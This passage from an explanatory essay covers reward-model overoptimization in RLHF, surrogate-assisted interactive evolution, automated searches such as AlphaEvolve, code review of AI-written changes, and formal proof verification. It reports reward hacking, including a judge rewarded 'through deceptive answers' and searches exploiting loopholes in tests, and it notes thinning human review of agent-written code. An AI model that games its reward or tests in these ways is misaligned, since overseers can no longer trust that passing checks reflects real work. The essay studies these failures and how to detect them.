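Optimization can also exploit ensembles, which combine several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or using the lowest one, so that a single model's error counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach with a gold model in place of the human. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews such work and reports that ensembles withstand optimization better if their members start from separately pretrained models than if they differ only in later training.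 Even then, the members share some errors that optimization can exploit.

An ensemble trained on one user's clicks would have the same problem. In the earlier eyebrow example, the user had seen only thicknesses from 0 to 5. Straight lines fitted to different subsets of those scores would all favour a thickness of 10 over one of 6, because the user had not yet seen and scored any thicker eyebrows that could correct them.

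### Fresh judgments during the search

The failure of Christiano and colleagues' Pong players suggests that new judgments matter more than a better model. Developers of language models came to a similar conclusion. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how the reward model became unreliable at high scores, so developers had people label the improved language model's answers and then retrained the reward model. This worked but was slow and expensive.

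Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score ends β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. Two rounds add 0.69β*d* and four add 1.39β*d*, so each extra round helps less. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

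Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold model again served as the labeller, comparing pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. This may be partly because the pooled data set was up to four times as large. The simulated labeller's preferences also never changed, so old comparisons stayed correct. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence. The same trade-off arises in interactive evolution when a user's taste changes during the session.

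More frequent updates can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched one that had collected 200,000 before training began. They extrapolate that the reduction would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons. Their human was also simulated, and because the same simulator supplied the comparisons and judged the final answers, the evaluation could not reveal the simulator's errors.

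Choosing pairs by uncertainty has not always helped. Christiano and colleagues showed people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 test by Gleave and Irving in which choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

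Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark of answer pairs for which the better answer is known, and current models can do well. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on 90 per cent of pairs when it scored directly and 95 per cent when it reasoned first.

These accuracies are surprisingly poor predictors of what happens under optimization. The table lists five of Liu and colleagues' judges in order of their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement. The last column shows the gold judge's scores for language models trained against each judge.

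| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct scoring with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 14 billion, direct scoring | 87.8 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deceptive answers |

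The last two judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two reward models with comparable benchmark scores. Training with one kept improving the language model, while training with the other made it much worse at general, scientific and coding tasks, even though the predicted reward rose steadily. An earlier comparison, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it.

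Accuracy is more informative for best-of-*n* than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its benchmark scores are a strong guide to a reward model's best-of-*n* performance. For reinforcement learning, a good score is necessary but not sufficient. A likely reason is that best-of-*n* chooses among answers from an unchanged language model, while reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that the benchmark doesn't contain. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about benchmarks in general, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimization leads to.

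Interactive evolution has the same problem. A surrogate that correctly predicts 90 per cent of a user's choices on past screens may still fail on the candidates produced by 25 generations of search against it. A more relevant test would measure how well the surrogate predicts the user's choices on each new screen before it retrains on them. This requires no extra judgments, because the user makes those choices anyway.

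### From paid labellers to one user

Some of these methods need few enough comparisons for one person to make. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for a robot task, not many more than the 600 choices made by each participant who judged Miyazaki's animats. But the robot comparisons came with written instructions, such as to prefer the robot that moves to the right fastest, so another labeller could take over from a tired one. Nobody else can take over for someone breeding a picture to their own taste. Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons is also far beyond a normal session. At five seconds each, they would take nearly three hours, and comparing two written answers usually takes more than five seconds.

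Language-model developers also benefit from starting their reward models from pretrained language models. These already represent much of what makes one text differ from another, so they mainly have to learn from the comparisons which differences people care about. Most surrogates in interactive evolution start instead with a small network and a list of measurements. A pretrained image model could give them features such as mood or resemblance, which a picture's equation does not contain, and some automated searches use such a model as the judge. Pretraining does not remove the need for judgments, though, since Gao and colleagues' pretrained reward models still needed about 2,000 comparisons.

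The limit on distance from the starting point is the hardest thing to carry over to interactive evolution. A language model already writes reasonable answers before this training, so developers can stop after a small change and still have something useful. Interactive evolution often starts with random candidates, and its users want something they have not seen before, so staying close to the start would defeat the purpose.

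An evolutionary search moves further from its starting point with each generation, as reinforcement learning does with each step. Gao and colleagues found that this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, but only with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling. Nobody has measured where the turning point lies for a surrogate trained on one person's clicks.

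The user's choices could help show how many generations to run on the current surrogate before returning to the user. The program could save the best candidates from generations 5, 15 and 25 of the same search and show them together on the next screen, in random order. If the user regularly preferred those from generation 15, that would indicate that 25 generations were too many, and the program could return to the user sooner. The check would take up a few places on each screen, but unlike a gold model's score, it would measure this user's preferences.

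## Automated search whose output exceeds human review

When interactive evolution uses a surrogate model, the user still returns every few generations and can correct the model's mistakes, but many recent automated searches run from start to finish without showing anyone a candidate. Human approval is instead represented by a test that someone wrote beforehand, a pretrained model that someone chose as the judge, or a limited set of human answers used to train part of the objective. A judgment in this section can be a choice between images, a review of a code change or an expert's verdict on a paper, so each count is given with its unit.

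### Approving the test

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. The user provides a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs each new program and gives it one or more scores. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, for example, the function checks that the resulting graph has the property and returns its size. A large language model reads some of the better programs so far and proposes changes to them. The system scores the results, stores them and repeats the cycle without anyone having to judge a candidate.

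AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals from the language model, but it can try far more solutions than that. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, mostly by evolving programs that search for solutions. Each program could try millions of solutions in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so a thousand programs could try billions.

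The human effort goes into the test and the instructions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of other AlphaEvolve users, spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Published mathematical problems often come with a quantity to maximise, which may explain part of the difference.

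A test can also be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the test instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the test checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and the test checks only 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

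This is the same overoptimization that affects reward models, but it takes less work to correct. Once someone notices the loophole, they can fix the test, and the computer can rescore every stored candidate without further human judgments.

Someone still has to inspect the winning results to notice a loophole. This is feasible when each search produces one result, and Georgiev and colleagues describe the outcomes for all 67 problems, including the failures. An exact test also lets other people compare systems without a panel of judges. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

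### A pretrained model as the judge

Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to put into an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade these qualities and add the grades to the program's other scores. *OMNI* (2023) gives such a model a larger role. It aims to train agents that keep learning new skills, and uses a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, to choose tasks that people would find interesting. The paper argues that the model has already learned from human writing what people find interesting, so the search needs no new human ratings.

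A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses the model to write the code for each task. The archive of earlier tasks is too long to fit in one prompt, so the program retrieves the ones most similar to the new task. The model compares the new task with these and classifies it as interesting or not, for instance based on whether it is surprising or worthwhile. If the retrieval misses a near-duplicate, the model may accept a task that is not new.

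*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies quality-diversity search to short texts such as opinions and stories. This kind of search keeps many good candidates that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. A language model rates the quality of each story and classifies it, for example by genre.

People took part in this experiment only at the end. Co-authors and selected colleagues read sets of finished texts without knowing which method had produced them, rated their quality and labelled their characteristics. This check is useful because it tests the model's evaluations of texts that the search selected, where errors are most likely to matter. Independent readers would have made it stronger. The ratings are also evidence only about the texts that people read.

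### Human judgments that train part of the objective

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use human judgments to learn what counts as different. A person sees three candidates and says which of the last two is more similar to the first. The program learns to place candidates on a map so that similar ones are close together. If the person chose the second candidate, the error for that judgment is:

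*L* = max(0, *m* + *D*₁₂ − *D*₁₃)

*D*₁₂ and *D*₁₃ are the distances on the map from the first candidate to the second and third, and *m* is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the error is 0.5. With the same margin, the error is zero when the third candidate is at least one unit further from the first than the second is.

The search divides the map into cells and keeps the best candidate in each, much as Sfikas and colleagues' program did with apartment layouts. A separate formula measures quality, which for images means how well each picture matches a text prompt. A person who judges two pictures to be alike is therefore not endorsing either one, and may dislike both.

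| Task | Similarity judgments | Source of the judgments | Candidates evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 1,000 | A formula | 100,000 |
| Robot in a maze | 200 | A formula | 200,000 |
| Images for one prompt | 10,000 | A model trained on about 20,000 human-labelled sets of three images | 1,000 or 2,000 |

Ding and colleagues report 2,000 images, but their settings of 200 rounds with five images each would produce 1,000. In either case, the program used more similarity judgments than images, and far more than one person could make in a session. The maze task needed only 200 judgments, but a simulated user made them.

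The timing of the judgments strongly affected the results. On the robot arm task, Ding and colleagues scored each search from 0 to 100 by how many cells it filled and how good the candidates in them were. Collecting all 1,000 judgments on random candidates at the start gave a score of 54.5. Spreading the 1,000 judgments over four updates during the search raised the score to 72.5, close to the 74.8 achieved with the correct measure of difference. Reversing 5 per cent of the judgments had little effect, but reversing 20 per cent lowered the score to 62.6.

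These scores count every candidate the search produced. The candidates it kept at the end, which a user would receive, scored only 56.4. In the maze, they scored 22.5, compared with 42.7 for the correct measure, and the updates during the search did not improve the results. The learned map probably put some very different candidates in the same cell, so the program discarded all but one of them.

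To check the image results, Ding and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare a grid of 16 images from their method with 16 from ordinary sampling. They collected 50 evaluations for each of 100 prompts. Workers preferred the new method's images in 58 per cent of cases and the ordinary ones in 32 per cent. Each grid showed 4 per cent of a final set of 400 images. Workers were paid one cent per evaluation, so earning six dollars an hour meant finishing ten a minute, with six seconds each time to compare 32 images and answer two questions.

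The human check showed that people do not always want more diversity, which the automatic scores could not reveal. For one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers found the new method's images more varied, but more than half preferred the less varied set. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which learns a similar measure from human answers, also reports more diverse results.

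A random sample can support a claim about results that nobody has seen. If a search delivers 30,000 results and a person checks a random 300 and finds them all acceptable, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rest are unacceptable. But the same sample would probably miss a fault as rare as the one-in-10,000 quirk in the theory section. The calculation assumes that the person examines the 300th result as carefully as the first.

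### Code reviewers with twice the work

Software companies provide evidence about how reviewers respond when their work grows faster than their number. Developers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before merging. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

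Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests by the end, even though the percentage they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the review shares apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

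Yet the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. A steady merge rate shows that the extra work did not pile up unmerged, but it is almost no evidence of how carefully people reviewed that work, since approving everything without looking would produce a merge rate of 100 per cent.

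Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review. A wave of changes that obviously broke the product would have raised the revert rate, so He and colleagues can argue against a sudden drop in quality. But a developer reverts a change only after noticing a problem. Suppose 2 per cent of changes have a serious defect and developers notice and revert half of these, giving a revert rate of 1 per cent. If defects double to 4 per cent but developers notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1 per cent.

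He and colleagues also looked for repairs made without a revert. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so most of the difference reflects how busy the authors were. None of these measures detects code that works today but is hard to maintain.

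Flat rates could also have a more favourable explanation, that the AI reviewers caught the defects people would have caught. To tell these explanations apart, the company could have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes, including some with planted defects. The share of planted defects that the original reviewers caught would measure their care directly.

### Which changes go unreviewed

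Other studies of code review seem to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most of their AI-assisted open-source pull requests without an explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Part of the difference may come from how the studies count, since a few busy projects that skip reviews can dominate a total even if most projects review nearly everything.

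*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar among contributors at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

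The review rate was lowest, at below 30 per cent, for a group the paper calls "fleet operators". Part of this decline came from changes in which repositories were active. Among repositories active throughout, the group's rate was 40 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use. Colleagues had therefore reviewed the group's work less often from the beginning.

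More comments do not necessarily mean better coverage, because reviewers can pay more attention to each change they open while opening a smaller share of them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, although pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average. Similarly, He and colleagues found about 9 per cent more human comments on AI-written changes of a given size.

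Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that such projects merged without review 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests, 41 per cent of their changes that reorganised code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rate was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. The paper interprets this as projects deciding what to review according to perceived risk.

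A faulty test does less immediate damage than a faulty bug fix, so the order makes sense for a single change. But AlphaEvolve's users don't have to read its candidates because they have approved the test. If nobody reads the tests an agent writes, passing them is weak evidence that the agent's other code works.

### Two papers and their expert judges

Research is even harder to review in bulk. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model credits and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

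The authors knew the subject well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the poor quality unambiguous. The study's main limitation is that it covered only two papers, because grading took experts days.

Ordinary peer review handles more papers but is noisy. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can exploit this by submitting many generated papers and reporting only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will be accepted. The search then exploits human judges' random errors, just as it can exploit a surrogate's errors.

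The agents requested dozens of reviews of their own drafts from other AI tools, and none recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. In this case, a model could have screened out both papers before an expert spent days on them. Because both papers were bad, it remains unclear whether the model would have passed a good one.

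### Formal proof in place of repeated checking

Mathematicians can check results without depending on a reader's attention. The proof assistant Lean is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its own formal language, and it is equally strict no matter how many proofs it has already checked.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve could measure its sets only for particular primes, so a general claim needed a proof. In three dimensions, a second AI system derived formulas for the size of the sets, and the researchers compared these with the measured sizes. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the measurements, so the researchers had to check those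 proofs themselves.

OpenAI faced the same limit on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that Lean proofs cover about 42 per cent of the main results.

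If the same share applies to the manuscripts, about 420 of them have no formal proof of their main result. Reviewing these at two days each would take one expert almost four working years, and no single expert could cover all the fields. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

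The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this figure is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would let others judge how selective the release was.

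Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is divisible by seven. This statement is true only because no such numbers exist, so it is useless. Reading the definitions and the final statement usually takes far less effort than checking every step of the proof.

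Lean also cannot establish that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions. A website had listed the problems as "open" because its owner knew of no solutions. Valid formal proofs of all ten would not have exposed the mistake.

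A correct proof can also be unintelligible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If Lean has verified the proof, he can trust the result without reading it, but he cannot learn a new method from it or judge whether its ideas would help with another problem.
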